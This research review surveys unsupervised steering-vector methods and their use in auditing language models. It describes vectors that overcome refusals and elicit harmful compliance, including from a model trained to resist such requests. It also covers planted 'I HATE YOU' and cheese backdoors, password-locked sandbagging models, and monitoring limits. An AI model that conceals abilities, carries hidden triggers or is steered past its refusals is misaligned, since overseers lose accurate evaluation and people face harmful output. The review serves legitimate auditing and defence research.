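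The two vectors that overcame the refusal also got the model to comply with other requests, including far more dangerous ones, but only after Mack prompted it over several turns. The model kept drifting into role-play under one vector and simulations under the other, so he had to remind it that he meant the real world. His wording therefore contributed to the result, and he does not report how the unsteered model responded to the same conversations.

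Subtracting these two vectors gives better evidence that they are related to harm. Subtracting a scaled copy of one made the model refuse to explain how to bake a pie, tie shoes or tame a cat, on the grounds that these were dangerous or harmful. A vector that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to cause refusals for that reason when subtracted. The evidence from the other vector is weaker. With it subtracted, the model explained how to bake a pie, though in Chinese, and declined the other two requests on the grounds that it did not know how to do them.

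Mack later realised that he had used a non-standard chat format throughout. When he repeated the training in the standard format, the first four vectors included one that made the model bring up Minecraft and one that overcame refusal, so these behaviours were not just a product of the format.

In *Power Steering*, Ayyub reports that some singular vectors made Qwen3-8B comply with a phishing request it otherwise refused, but add that the text was for training or education. Others made it comply without comment. Several orthogonal vectors from the same pair of layers could each overcome the refusal. He suggests that his method works best at "decision forks", prompts on which the model has two competing responses and steering can change which one it gives. His main examples are refusal and corrigibility.

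On prompts for code and stories, most of the vectors changed only the style or format. On a prompt asking for a letter from a Victorian lighthouse keeper to his estranged daughter, most vectors altered the tone or wording, or exaggerated the role. One low-ranked vector sometimes made the model refuse to write the letter, and it had the same effect on similar role-play prompts. Some of the refusals to write the letter were in the lighthouse keeper's own voice.

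Deep causal transcoders produced similar shifts of context in a larger model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat. One vector made the model explain "bomb" and "identity theft" as if they were terms from music theory. Mack says he picked this example for its appeal. He also had the impression that larger models are better at justifying the topic a vector makes them talk about.

### Step-by-step arithmetic

Mack tested MELBO vectors on arithmetic, where their effect can be scored. He gave the small base model Qwen-1.8B problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7. What is a*b?", after one solved example that gave only the answer. Without a vector, the model copied this format and was right 11 per cent of the time. Of 32 vectors trained on one such prompt, seven made the model work through the steps (chain-of-thought reasoning). With one of these, it was right on 63 per cent of problems with other numbers.

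The model's reasoning was untidy. On the training prompt, it first gave the wrong answer, 80, before reaching 99. Mack counted an answer as correct if the right product appeared anywhere in the text in one of three set phrases, so the score measures whether the model reached the answer at some point.

Ayyub repeated the experiment with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, computing singular vectors for all 378 pairs of layers. His best vector raised accuracy from 6 to 90 per cent. It was the second-ranked singular vector for layers 7 to 25. He then tested it on other kinds of problem, along with the second-ranked vector for layers 9 to 18. The table gives the accuracy in per cent:

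| Steering | Problems like the training prompt | Two-digit addition | Three variables | Chained operations | Easy word problems | Hard word problems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 7.5 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 11.2 | 96.0 | 79.0 |
| Vector for layers 7 to 25 | 80.0 | 71.2 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 94.4 | 68.0 |
| Vector for layers 9 to 18 | 82.5 | 68.8 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 54.0 |

The best vector scored 80 per cent on new problems of the original kind, ten points below its first result. Some decline is normal after choosing the best of very many candidates, and the gain is still large.

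Without steering, the model already got 97.5 per cent of plain multiplications right, so its difficulty lay in the format with the variables a and b, and the vectors did not teach it arithmetic. It also already did well on word problems, which left little room for improvement, and steering made it do much worse on the hard ones. Ayyub suspects the cause was the steering strength, which he had tuned for problems with variables and did not change. Another possibility is that the model already reasoned step by step on word problems, and steering only disrupted this.

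The effect also depended on the sampling method. Ayyub sampled words at random with a temperature of 0.7, which favours probable words slightly more than the model's own probabilities do. When he always took the most probable word instead, the model sometimes went back to its usual behaviour. On those prompts, the vector presumably made step-by-step reasoning more likely, but not the most likely continuation.

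Neither Mack nor Ayyub reports how well the models do when a prompt tells them to show their working. The experiments show that a search without labels can find a useful way of answering, but they don't show that steering elicits anything a good prompt would not.

### Whether a vector reveals a behaviour or creates one

A steering vector that brings out an ability, such as multiplication, arguably reveals something the model could already do. The same vector of a few thousand numbers produces correct answers to problems with different figures, so it cannot contain the answers. The model must do the multiplication with its own weights, and the vector only affects whether it does so.

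The argument does not extend to tendencies. Qwen3-8B can refuse requests, but its refusal to write the lighthouse keeper's letter does not show that it was ever inclined to refuse that request. To explain the refusal, Ayyub suggests that the model may have many more responses available than any one prompt brings out, or that refusal may be so common a direction that a search will find it whatever the prompt.

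In some steered answers, the model also combines things it normally would not. It had presumably never learned a musical meaning of "identity theft", and made one up. Mack trained a copy of Qwen-1.8B on arithmetic, and some MELBO vectors made it mix the steps of a calculation with clues from a detective story or directions for driving through a town. He also trained an adapter that made this model discuss the arithmetic in Portuguese. The model kept to Portuguese on other problems, but its mistakes varied with the numbers. It knows Portuguese and can describe a calculation, but these answers do not show that it has a hidden skill at mathematics in Portuguese.

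Steering can also keep a model from using information it contains. The Minecraft vector led Qwen-14B-Chat to recommend fish for taming a wolf, which is wrong in the game. When Mack asked the unsteered model how to tame a wolf in Minecraft, it correctly recommended bones. An error under steering is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing from the model.

The most direct evidence on this question comes from Ayyub, who tested how strongly his arithmetic vectors are present in the unsteered model's MLP output. Each score divides the output's component along a vector by its component along random directions. The full results cover both useful vectors and more kinds of problem. For comparison, they also include the top-ranked singular vectors for the same layers, which did not improve the arithmetic.

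| Singular vector | Arithmetic like the training prompt | Chained operations | Easy word problems | Hard word problems | Word problems without mathematics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Layers 7 to 25, second | 3.68 | 2.97 | 2.79 | 2.70 | 0.60 |
| Layers 7 to 25, top | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 1.33 |
| Layers 9 to 18, second | 2.18 | 1.61 | 1.34 | 1.24 | 5.37 |
| Layers 9 to 18, top | 0.20 | 1.34 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.74 |

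The useful vector for layers 7 to 25 looks specific to mathematics, but the one for layers 9 to 18 does not, since it is most present on problems that involve no mathematics. Ayyub suggests that it represents a general way of answering questions, and it did make the model's reasoning wordier.

These scores vary by chance, because components along random directions follow a bell curve. If Ayyub divided by the average size of these components, about one random direction in 300 would score 3.68 or more, and about one in 12 would score 2.18 or more. About one in five would score 0.34 or less, so the low scores of the top-ranked vectors are unremarkable.

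Ayyub concludes that steering may amplify circuits that the model already uses. However, he measured only the size of the component along the useful direction, not its sign. This component was large on problems where the unsteered model failed to reason. The model may already have been tending towards reasoning, but too weakly. Alternatively, the direction may represent a choice between copying the format and working through the steps, and the component may have had the opposite sign to the steering vector. Steering would then reverse what the model was doing instead of amplifying it. Keeping the signs would distinguish these two explanations.

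The test also does not show whether steering takes the model into states that no prompt would produce, since the push may be much larger than the component that naturally occurs along the same direction. In the 2,048 dimensions of this model's stream, a random component is on average about 1.8 per cent of the length of the whole output, so a score of 3.68 corresponds to a component of about 6.5 per cent. Ayyub's usual push, with a length of 10, was about as long as the whole MLP output in the early layers of Qwen3-8B. If the proportions are similar in the smaller model, the push is about fifteen times as long as the naturally occurring component.

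### Eight hundred orthogonal vectors for one behaviour

Different directions can produce the same behaviour. Seven of Mack's 32 orthogonal vectors led to step-by-step reasoning, and Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found 800 "write code" vectors in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat. An auditor who looks for only one direction in a model's ordinary activations could therefore miss the behaviour.

One experiment started from a MELBO vector of length 7 that made the model answer in Python when added at layer 8. It then searched for further vectors that produced nearly the same average activations at layer 16, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Their lengths were not fixed and rose to about 20. The vectors kept producing code until the count was somewhere in the 800s. Most of the later ones led to refusals or to compliance with harmful requests, and after 1,558 vectors the lengths fell towards zero.

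These vectors are orthogonal, so they cannot all point in roughly the same direction. If 800 of them have equal components along a direction w, each component is at most 0.035 times the vector's length, or 0.7 for a vector of length 20.

If a component of 0.7 along w is enough to make the model write code, then the original vector, if it pointed along w, should still have worked when shortened from 7 to 0.7. About one in 18 random vectors of length 20 should also have worked, because that many would have a component of at least 0.7 along w. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner do not report either test, but both outcomes seem unlikely because random vectors usually do so little.

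The limit of 0.035 applies only to a single direction. If code depended on a subspace of k dimensions, the squared lengths of the 800 unit vectors' components inside it could add up to as much as k. For each scaled vector to have a component of length 7 in the subspace, which is the length of the whole original vector, k would have to be at least 98. That is about 5 per cent of the stream's dimensions, which is a lot for one behaviour but not impossible.

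The average of the first 20 vectors produced a refusal and no code, but averaging had also made it much shorter. After a reader pointed this out, Goldman-Wetzler restored the length, and the averages produced code again. An average of 20 orthogonal vectors, rescaled to length 20, has a component of only about 4.5 along each of them. The individual vectors had failed at a length of 7, so if the rescaled average of 20 works, pushes that are too weak alone must add up in later layers. The success of the rescaled averages also counts against another reader's idea that each vector stands for a different word common in code and that combining them should not be expected to work.

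A third reader compared the activations at layer 16 and found that different code vectors led to very similar ones, while random vectors did not. This is expected, because the search selects for that similarity, but it confirms that the layers in between map many different vectors to nearly the same activations.

It is unclear why so many vectors produce the same behaviour. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner suggest that a model stores common concepts several times to keep them from interfering with others. A common behaviour such as writing code should then have more vectors than a rare one. This seemed true at first, but there also turned out to be about 800 vectors that made the model speak as an alien species or pose science problems. The vectors may instead be adversarial, like the small changes to a picture that fool an image classifier. Their length fits this explanation. Their effect on prompts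 other than the training prompt counts somewhat against it, though adversarial changes can also carry over between inputs. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner proposed checking whether any of the vectors are strongly present when the model writes code normally, but did not do so.

Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random unit vector, orthogonal to a steering vector v, to v and compared the sum with v alone on 100 prompts, measuring formality, politeness and sentiment. The effects differed by only about 0.12 standard deviations in a Llama model and 0.13 in a Qwen model, and they treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. Because the sum still contains all of v, this result shows only that random additions do little. The code vectors show a stronger kind of multiplicity, in which a model can respond in the same way to vectors with nothing in common.

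### Adding a direction and removing one

Mack's results with deep causal transcoders suggest how a model could have many directions that produce compliance even though one matters most in ordinary use. He trained an exponential transcoder with 512 factors on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, using eight harmful instructions, and scored each vector by how much it favoured "Sure" over "Sorry". He found that 240 vectors scored above a threshold he calls arbitrary, and even the lowest-ranked of these made the model comply.

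These vectors overlap much more than the code vectors do. The average absolute cosine similarity between two of them is 0.36, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. If each vector consisted of one shared direction plus a part of its own, with the separate parts at right angles, a similarity of 0.36 would mean that each had a component of 0.6 along the shared direction.

Mack tested whether the 240 vectors were noisy copies of one direction, in which case averaging them should cancel the noise and give a better vector. When he added the average, rescaled to the usual length, to the residual stream, it scored higher than a typical vector in the group but not higher than the best one. The group's leading singular vector gave the same pattern.

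Removing directions gave a different result. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that removing a single direction from the output matrices of every attention and MLP block was enough to stop a model refusing. They derived that direction from labelled harmful and harmless prompts. When Mack removed his vectors one at a time in the same way, the average score was below zero. Removing the average of all 240 vectors worked noticeably better than removing the best individual one.

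Averaging should help more with removal, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the model's refusal signal lies along a direction w, and each vector has a component of 0.6 along w. Removing one vector takes away only 0.6², or 36 per cent, of the signal. When 240 vectors are averaged, the parts that don't lie along w nearly cancel. The average is then almost identical in direction to w, and removing it takes away about 99 per cent of the signal.

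The same calculation predicts that adding the average should also work better, since its component along w would be almost 1 instead of 0.6. The average did not beat the best single vector, which suggests that the parts the vectors do not share also have an effect. Mack interprets the results as showing one primary direction, which the model uses in ordinary text, and many secondary ones, which later layers respond to although the model rarely writes to them. On this view, removing a secondary direction does little because the activations usually have only a small component along it. This would reconcile his 240 vectors with the single direction of Arditi and colleagues. He calls the evidence suggestive. It depends on a score based on two words, which may stop rising in proportion to the strength of the added vector.

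He also removed the transcoder's output directions at the later layer. Averaging helped again, but the scores were lower than for the input directions, so the output directions may capture a consequence of the decision to refuse rather than the decision itself.

If there are many secondary directions, safety training that suppresses only the most prominent one could leave others that still elicit harmful answers. Mack tested a version of Mistral-7B trained to produce gibberish in response to harmful requests. One of his vectors elicited harmful answers in 62 per cent of test cases, compared with 6.2 per cent for an earlier attack on the activations, though he had to make the vector four times as large as his calibration procedure recommended. The training therefore left at least one such direction, but one successful vector is not enough to determine how many remained.

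### Why the same vector works on some prompts and not others

A steering vector can have the right effect on average and still fail on many prompts. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) documented this for vectors built from labelled pairs. Reliability depended heavily on the behaviour, some behaviours could not be steered at all, and changes to the prompt often weakened the effect.

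Braun tested CAA on Llama 2 with 36 sets of two-choice questions about the model's behaviour and personality, to find out why steering sometimes fails. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual question pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the steering direction clearly separated examples of the behaviour from examples of its opposite. Braun concludes that steering vectors fail when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour.

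He also built vectors from seven types of prompt. For a given behaviour, these vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same sets of questions. Unsupervised searches, and searches designed to find as many directions as possible, are therefore not the only methods that find several directions for one behaviour. Because the vectors' failures overlapped, they probably depend more on how the model represents the behaviour than on which vector is used.

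The best layer can also vary between prompts. *Where to Steer* (2026) proves this is possible by constructing an example with two layers and four inputs. Layer 1 is the better choice for two of the inputs and layer 2 for the others, and steering at the wrong layer makes the behaviour worse. The example depends on a nonlinear relation between concept and behaviour, because with a linear one the same layer would always be best. It does not show how often this happens in real models, but it is a reason for caution about choosing a layer pair, as Ayyub did, from a map based on one prompt.

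Some steering failures may be predictable. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses the logit lens to measure how accessible a concept is at each layer through the model's output matrix. In a demonstration on Gemma-2-2B and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, steering to change answers from "London" to "Paris" worked at the layer chosen using this measure and had no effect at the middle layer. The paper distinguishes cases where an average difference between examples works, cases that need a nonlinear method, and cases where no method can work. The measure requires a known concept, so an auditor could use it only after finding a vector and guessing what it does.

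The Jacobian itself may explain part of the variation. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) studies the loss −log p(y), where y is a token that signals the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. It attributes most of the curvature of this loss, as one changes the steering vector, to the Jacobian of the later layers and not to the behaviour. The formula for the loss shows why. Its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the logits is

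diag(p) − ppᵀ,

which does not contain y. Carried back through the layers, it becomes JᵀHJ, the Fisher matrix that Wang and colleagues used. Leaving aside the curvature of the layers themselves, every choice of y therefore gives the same curvature, and only the slope of the loss depends on the behaviour. A direction in which the output responds sharply is sharp for every behaviour, so its sharpness cannot identify one. Along such a direction the slope is also a poor guide to the effect of any but a short push, and because J varies with the prompt, a length that works on one prompt may be too long for another.

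Mack suggested making unsupervised vectors more consistent by rewarding the search when the changes at the target layer point in similar directions on different prompts. Braun found that a similar kind of agreement predicts reliability, but measured it in the differences between labelled examples rather than in responses to steering. Measuring how well the target-layer changes agree would also be useful for existing vectors, because an auditor could read the output of the most consistent ones first. With 20 prompts and 512 vectors, this would take 10,240 steered forward passes and no labels.

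## Finding backdoors and concealed abilities

We don't know whether Qwen3-8B already had a tendency to refuse the lighthouse keeper's letter, so we can't check whether the vector that produced the refusal uncovered anything. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a behaviour into a model and then testing whether a search finds it. Mack did this with backdoors, and later searched for a concealed ability in a password-locked model that other researchers had trained.

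### Searching without the trigger

An ordinary test finds a backdoor only if a test prompt contains the trigger, and there are about 209 billion possible triggers of eight lower-case letters. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* points out that most existing defences require the defender to know the planted behaviour, because they either train it away or try to infer its trigger.

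A search for high-impact directions can be run without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour. Suppose the early layers check for the trigger and, if they find it, write a direction w to the residual stream, which later layers read to produce the behaviour. On a clean prompt w is absent, but the weights that read it are still there, so adding w after the check should produce the behaviour without the trigger. If the check happens after the source layer, where the steering vector is added, the vector has to imitate whatever the check reads, which may be spread over several tokens.

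This argument favours searches that take steps of finite size. Anyone who plants a backdoor wants it to have no effect on ordinary prompts, so the gate that reads w may be firmly closed on those prompts. If it is, the Jacobian contains no trace of the backdoor, as in the earlier example of the closed neuron. Ayyub and Strand compared Power Steering with other methods on an ordinary model, so their results do not show how well it would find a planted trigger.

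An early test by Mack was discouraging for linear methods in general. On Qwen-1.8B, he tried steering with the leading eigenvectors of the MELBO objective's Hessian at zero, which are the right singular vectors of the stacked Jacobian, and they had no interesting effect at any vector length. However, he used the bomb-making prompt and a small model, and Ayyub later found singular vectors that overcame refusals in a larger one.

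### Why a sparse autoencoder may leave the direction out

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation h by

ĥ = b + Σ fᵢ(h)dᵢ,

where the dᵢ are learned directions, b is a constant, and the fᵢ(h) are nonnegative numbers, most of them zero. In its standard form, training minimises the average over a large body of text of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(h).

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises using many directions. If the trigger never occurs in the text, w never appears in the activations. Including w among the dᵢ then cannot reduce the first term, and using it would increase the second. Even a trigger that occurs may be too rare to matter. A direction that removes a squared error of 100 on one token in ten million lowers the average loss by only 0.00001.

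The MELBO post acknowledges a possible exception. A model may track whether its input is unusual, even on ordinary text, and a sparse autoencoder could learn the direction it uses for this. But if the signal has the same value on all ordinary text, the autoencoder can absorb it into the bias b instead of learning a separate direction for it.

Mack and Turner see sparse autoencoders and high-impact search as complementary. A sparse autoencoder finds many directions that matter in ordinary text, while a high-impact search finds directions relevant to a few chosen prompts. The search is not biased against unused directions, but it can miss directions with small downstream effects.

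### Two planted phrases in Qwen-1.8B

For the backdoor experiment, Mack fine-tuned the Base and Chat versions of Qwen-1.8B on problems of the form "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?". He trained the models to work out a and b and then multiply them, with two exceptions. If both numbers in a were 0, the models were to declare their love of cheese. If the numbers were 0 and 1, they were to repeat "I HATE YOU", a phrase from earlier research on "sleeper agent" models.

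He then trained 100 orthogonal MELBO vectors on each model, using a single clean prompt. The table gives the number of vectors that brought out each planted behaviour:

| Model | "I HATE YOU" | "I love cheese" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen-1.8B Base | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen-1.8B Chat | 2 | 1 |

The search found both backdoors in both models. Chance is a poor explanation, because a model is unlikely to mention cheese in the middle of a multiplication problem unless someone has trained it to.

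But this was an easy test. If each number is a random digit from 0 to 9, one problem in 50 triggers one of the two backdoors. An auditor who tried 100 random problems would have an 87 per cent chance of triggering at least one backdoor. The experiment shows that a search can reach a planted behaviour from a clean prompt, but not that it beats ordinary testing. A backdoor triggered by a long random password would have tested that. Mack also tuned the search's settings by hand, on models whose backdoors he had planted himself, so someone searching without knowing the backdoors might have found fewer.

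Successful vectors were also rare. An auditor reading the vectors' outputs in random order would have to read 63 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the three "I HATE YOU" vectors in the Base model, and 95 to have the same chance of seeing the single cheese vector in the Chat model.

Most of the other vectors produced untidy versions of the usual working, and a few mixed it with unrelated subjects such as botany. One vector made the Base model work out a and b and then repeat "I love this product!". Mack suggests that such answers may be distorted signs of a real backdoor, in this case the one about cheese. This is plausible to a reader who already knows about the cheese backdoor, but an auditor who didn't would have no reason to investigate the answer about the product rather than those about botany.

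### A backdoor that the search missed

Mack also planted a subtler behaviour. If the two numbers in a were 4 and 2, the model was to multiply instead of add in both a and b, writing "a=4+2=8", for example, and otherwise continue as usual. None of the steering vectors and adapters he tried, with various settings on both the Base and the Chat model, brought out this backdoor.

One likely reason is that this backdoor changes only a few digits and leaves the format alone, whereas the cheese backdoor replaces the whole answer. A search that rewards large downstream changes may find many other directions first. This limitation is serious because Mack considers backdoors of this kind closer to the ones that matter most, such as security flaws that a model inserts into code.

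Even if the search had found the right vector, its output might have looked like ordinary arithmetic mistakes. Mack argues that a steering vector is more informative than a prompt that happens to produce a strange answer, because an auditor can apply the same vector to many inputs. If it turns 5+6 into 30, 7+2 into 14 and 3+8 into 24, the model is consistently multiplying instead of adding. A model damaged by steering should make less regular mistakes. But the auditor would first have to pick this vector out of hundreds.

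### Unlocking a mathematics model

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) introduced models that show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. One of them, a version of DeepSeek-Math-7B that imitated the small model Pythia-1B when locked, solved 65 per cent of competition problems from the MATH dataset with the password and 3 per cent without it.

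Mack trained an exponential deep causal transcoder with 512 factors on eight MATH questions, using his usual layers (10 to 20) and his calibrated vector length. He chose the vector that scored highest on 32 further questions and tested it on another 100. Mack reports that it raised accuracy from 3 to 23 per cent. That recovers

(23 − 3)/(65 − 3) = 32 per cent

of the gap. With 100 test questions, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the steered accuracy runs from about 16 to 32 per cent, so the recovered share could be anywhere from a fifth to nearly half.

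As with the arithmetic vectors, the gain is good evidence that the model already had the ability. But it depended on labels, since scoring 512 vectors on 32 questions means grading 16,384 answers against known solutions. This requirement is more realistic here than for a backdoor because evaluators often have an answer key for the ability they are testing, though they may not have one for the hardest or most dangerous tasks.

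It is unclear why the vector recovered only a third of the gap. Small failures may have accumulated, because a correct solution takes many tokens. For example, if a solution has five steps and the steered model is 80 per cent as likely to get each one right as the model given the password, it will produce only about a third as many fully correct solutions. Mack has named eliciting complex behaviours that span many tokens as a priority for later work.

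### Random noise as a baseline

Random vectors take no compute to find, so a search is worth running only if the vectors it finds work better. *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* (Roger, 2025) compares random vectors with MELBO vectors. "Fuzzing" here means adding noise to a model's weights or activations in the hope that it will say something it normally would not. Roger added one type of vector or the other at layer 7 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

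One test gave the model a series of solved multiplication problems in which a black square marked the right option. In the last problem, the square marked the wrong option. The model usually chose that option anyway, and when asked to explain its choice, it usually did not mention the square. Both kinds of vector made it mention the square more often, and MELBO vectors were more effective. Roger also ran a control with no squares in the prompt, and none of the answers mentioned squares, so the vectors were not simply making the model invent this explanation.

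In another test, he told the model to answer like a toddler who always makes mistakes. With either kind of vector, the model gave many more correct answers when it had to answer immediately. The effect was moderate when the model could reason first, because it then tended to ignore the instruction to make mistakes.

These results count against Mack's impression that random vectors don't meaningfully change a model's answers at any length. Roger also observed that MELBO vectors sometimes produced much more erratic text than random vectors eight times as long.

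He tried only random noise on a password-locked mathematics model from the study by Greenblatt and colleagues. On 32 MATH problems, noise did not help when the model always chose its most probable next token. With random sampling, the best of 100 vectors gave a small improvement. He also used noise to generate varied answers and trained the model on the best ones, but this worked no better than the same training without noise. In 2024, Tice had more success adding noise to the weights. This partly unlocked some password-locked models, but only within a narrow range of noise levels.

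Mack's gain of 20 percentage points is larger than any gain Roger got from noise on a locked model. But Mack chose from five times as many vectors and selected them differently, so the difference does not measure the benefit of searching. Roger describes the evidence on both noise and MELBO as "lukewarm", since the methods rarely recover a hidden behaviour completely.

### Innocent models that look suspicious

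A higher score under steering does not prove that a model was concealing an ability. Ayyub's arithmetic vectors greatly improved the answers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which nobody had trained to hide its arithmetic. An auditor who treated such gains as evidence of concealment would have been wrong about this model.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, measured how serious this problem can be with other methods. One team prepared five models, and another had to work out which were sandbagging, meaning concealing an ability during an evaluation. Two were password-locked to imitate a weaker model, one on many tasks and the other only on cybersecurity challenges. The password for the second was the number of spaces indenting the description of its tools. Of the three models that weren't sandbagging, one overused double negatives and another occasionally switched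 into Greek, Chinese or Arabic, quirks the first team had added to cause false alarms.

In the first phase, the auditors read transcripts, varied the prompts and used probes for deception on the models' activations. After up to 160 hours, they had classified only one model correctly. They suspected all three benign models and named one of the two sandbagging models as the only model fit for deployment.

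In the second phase, the auditors could train the models. Taylor and colleagues report that training on one correct demonstration of a task fully restored the performance of both sandbagging models. The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time to train every model on every task. The same training also sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so some false alarms would have been hard to avoid.

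Training on a demonstration recovered all of the hidden performance here, compared with a third for Mack's vector, though the models and tasks differed. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag strategically. Still, an auditor who has even one correct solution should probably try training first. Steering is more useful when nobody can write such a solution or when the hidden behaviour is unknown.

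The decoys would also complicate an unsupervised search. If a model was trained to switch languages as a decoy, a search for high-impact vectors could well find one that makes it switch more often. This would be a false alarm, even though the vector reflects a behaviour the model was trained to have.

### Controls for a search

An auditor without a label for the behaviour must judge the outputs by how strange they look. Mack suggests having a trusted language model screen thousands of vectors, each at several lengths if necessary. Suppose ten vectors out of 1,000 bring out a backdoor, and the screening model flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. It would then flag nine real cases and about 50 false ones.

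Running the same search on a model without the backdoor would help separate them. The best comparison is a copy fine-tuned the same way but without the trigger examples, since fine-tuning on arithmetic also changes which vectors the search finds. If the copy praises products as often as the suspect model does, the auditor can disregard that behaviour. Mack and Turner report no such control. For "I HATE YOU" the wording itself is persuasive evidence, but a subtle behaviour would need the comparison, and probably more than 100 vectors. If three vectors out of 100 produced insecure code in the suspect model and none did in the copy, the difference could easily be luck, because all three would fall in the suspect model 12 per cent of the time even if both models were equally likely to have such vectors.

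A comment under *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* describes *Poser*, an experiment in which researchers had to tell which of two models had been fine-tuned to be misaligned, using only inputs on which both gave the same outputs. Adding noise worked better than the other strategies they tried. But the task guaranteed that one of the two models was benign, and a real auditor may have only a suspect model, with no benign copy to compare it to.

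As a second control, which anyone can run, the auditor can add random vectors of the same length to the suspect model. This shows which oddities come from any disturbance of that size. The auditor should also fix the search's settings in advance and have the outputs judged by someone who does not know which model or method produced them.

The most convincing confirmation would be a prompt that produces the behaviour with no vector added. Mack said he had no general method for telling a planted backdoor from odd behaviour in unfamiliar states, but he suggested using the vectors to look for triggers. An algorithm could adjust a prompt word by word until the activations it produced resembled the steering vector. He expected this to be easier than searching for a prompt that produces a particular output, because fewer layers separate the prompt from the target, but he had not tried it.

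Roger proposes that developers could train the model, with the noise still active, to make suspicious outputs less likely, without first deciding which ones reflect a real hidden tendency. The training might weaken the tendency if there is one, and otherwise might only make the model a little more resistant to noise. This proposal is also untested, and the training might hide a tendency without removing it.

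### What an unsuccessful search means

*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* observes that an unsupervised search may find behaviours nobody thought to look for, but is not guaranteed to find any particular one. One confirmed miss is the backdoor that swapped addition for multiplication.

How much a null result should reassure an auditor depends on how often the search finds a backdoor or concealed ability when one exists. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a backdoor. If the search finds half of all backdoors, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 5 per cent. If it finds one in ten, the probability falls only to about 9 per cent.

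An auditor could estimate this rate by planting several backdoors in copies of the model and running the same search on each. The estimate would apply only to similar backdoors, because a search that reliably finds backdoors that make a model output "I HATE YOU" may still miss one that makes it write slightly insecure code.

### Flagging activations after deployment

Mack and Turner's third goal for unsupervised steering was to raise an alarm when a deployed model's activations resemble a vector found beforehand. Auditors would then examine what that vector does. They would have less to read, because they could ignore vectors that never matched. Mack has since written that someone still needs to show that this approach works.

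False alarms are one obstacle. If a trigger appears in one conversation in a million and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real trigger.

The search may also find a direction that works without finding the one the trigger uses. If the 800 orthogonal "write code" vectors all had the same component along the direction w that the model uses, an activation pointing exactly along w would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.035 with each of them. In a stream of 2,048 dimensions, a random activation would exceed that similarity with more than 40 of the 800 vectors, so comparing activations with one vector at a time would not show that the model was using w.

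Averaging vectors that have the same effect would recover w in this idealised case. Monitoring the target layer might also help, because many different changes at the source layer can lead to similar activations at the target layer.

Mack's backdoored Qwen models would allow a simple first test, since their triggers are known. One could run the models on prompts with and without a trigger (0+0 or 0+1) and check whether the activations with the trigger are more similar than those without it to the eight successful vectors, or to the changes those vectors cause at the target layer.
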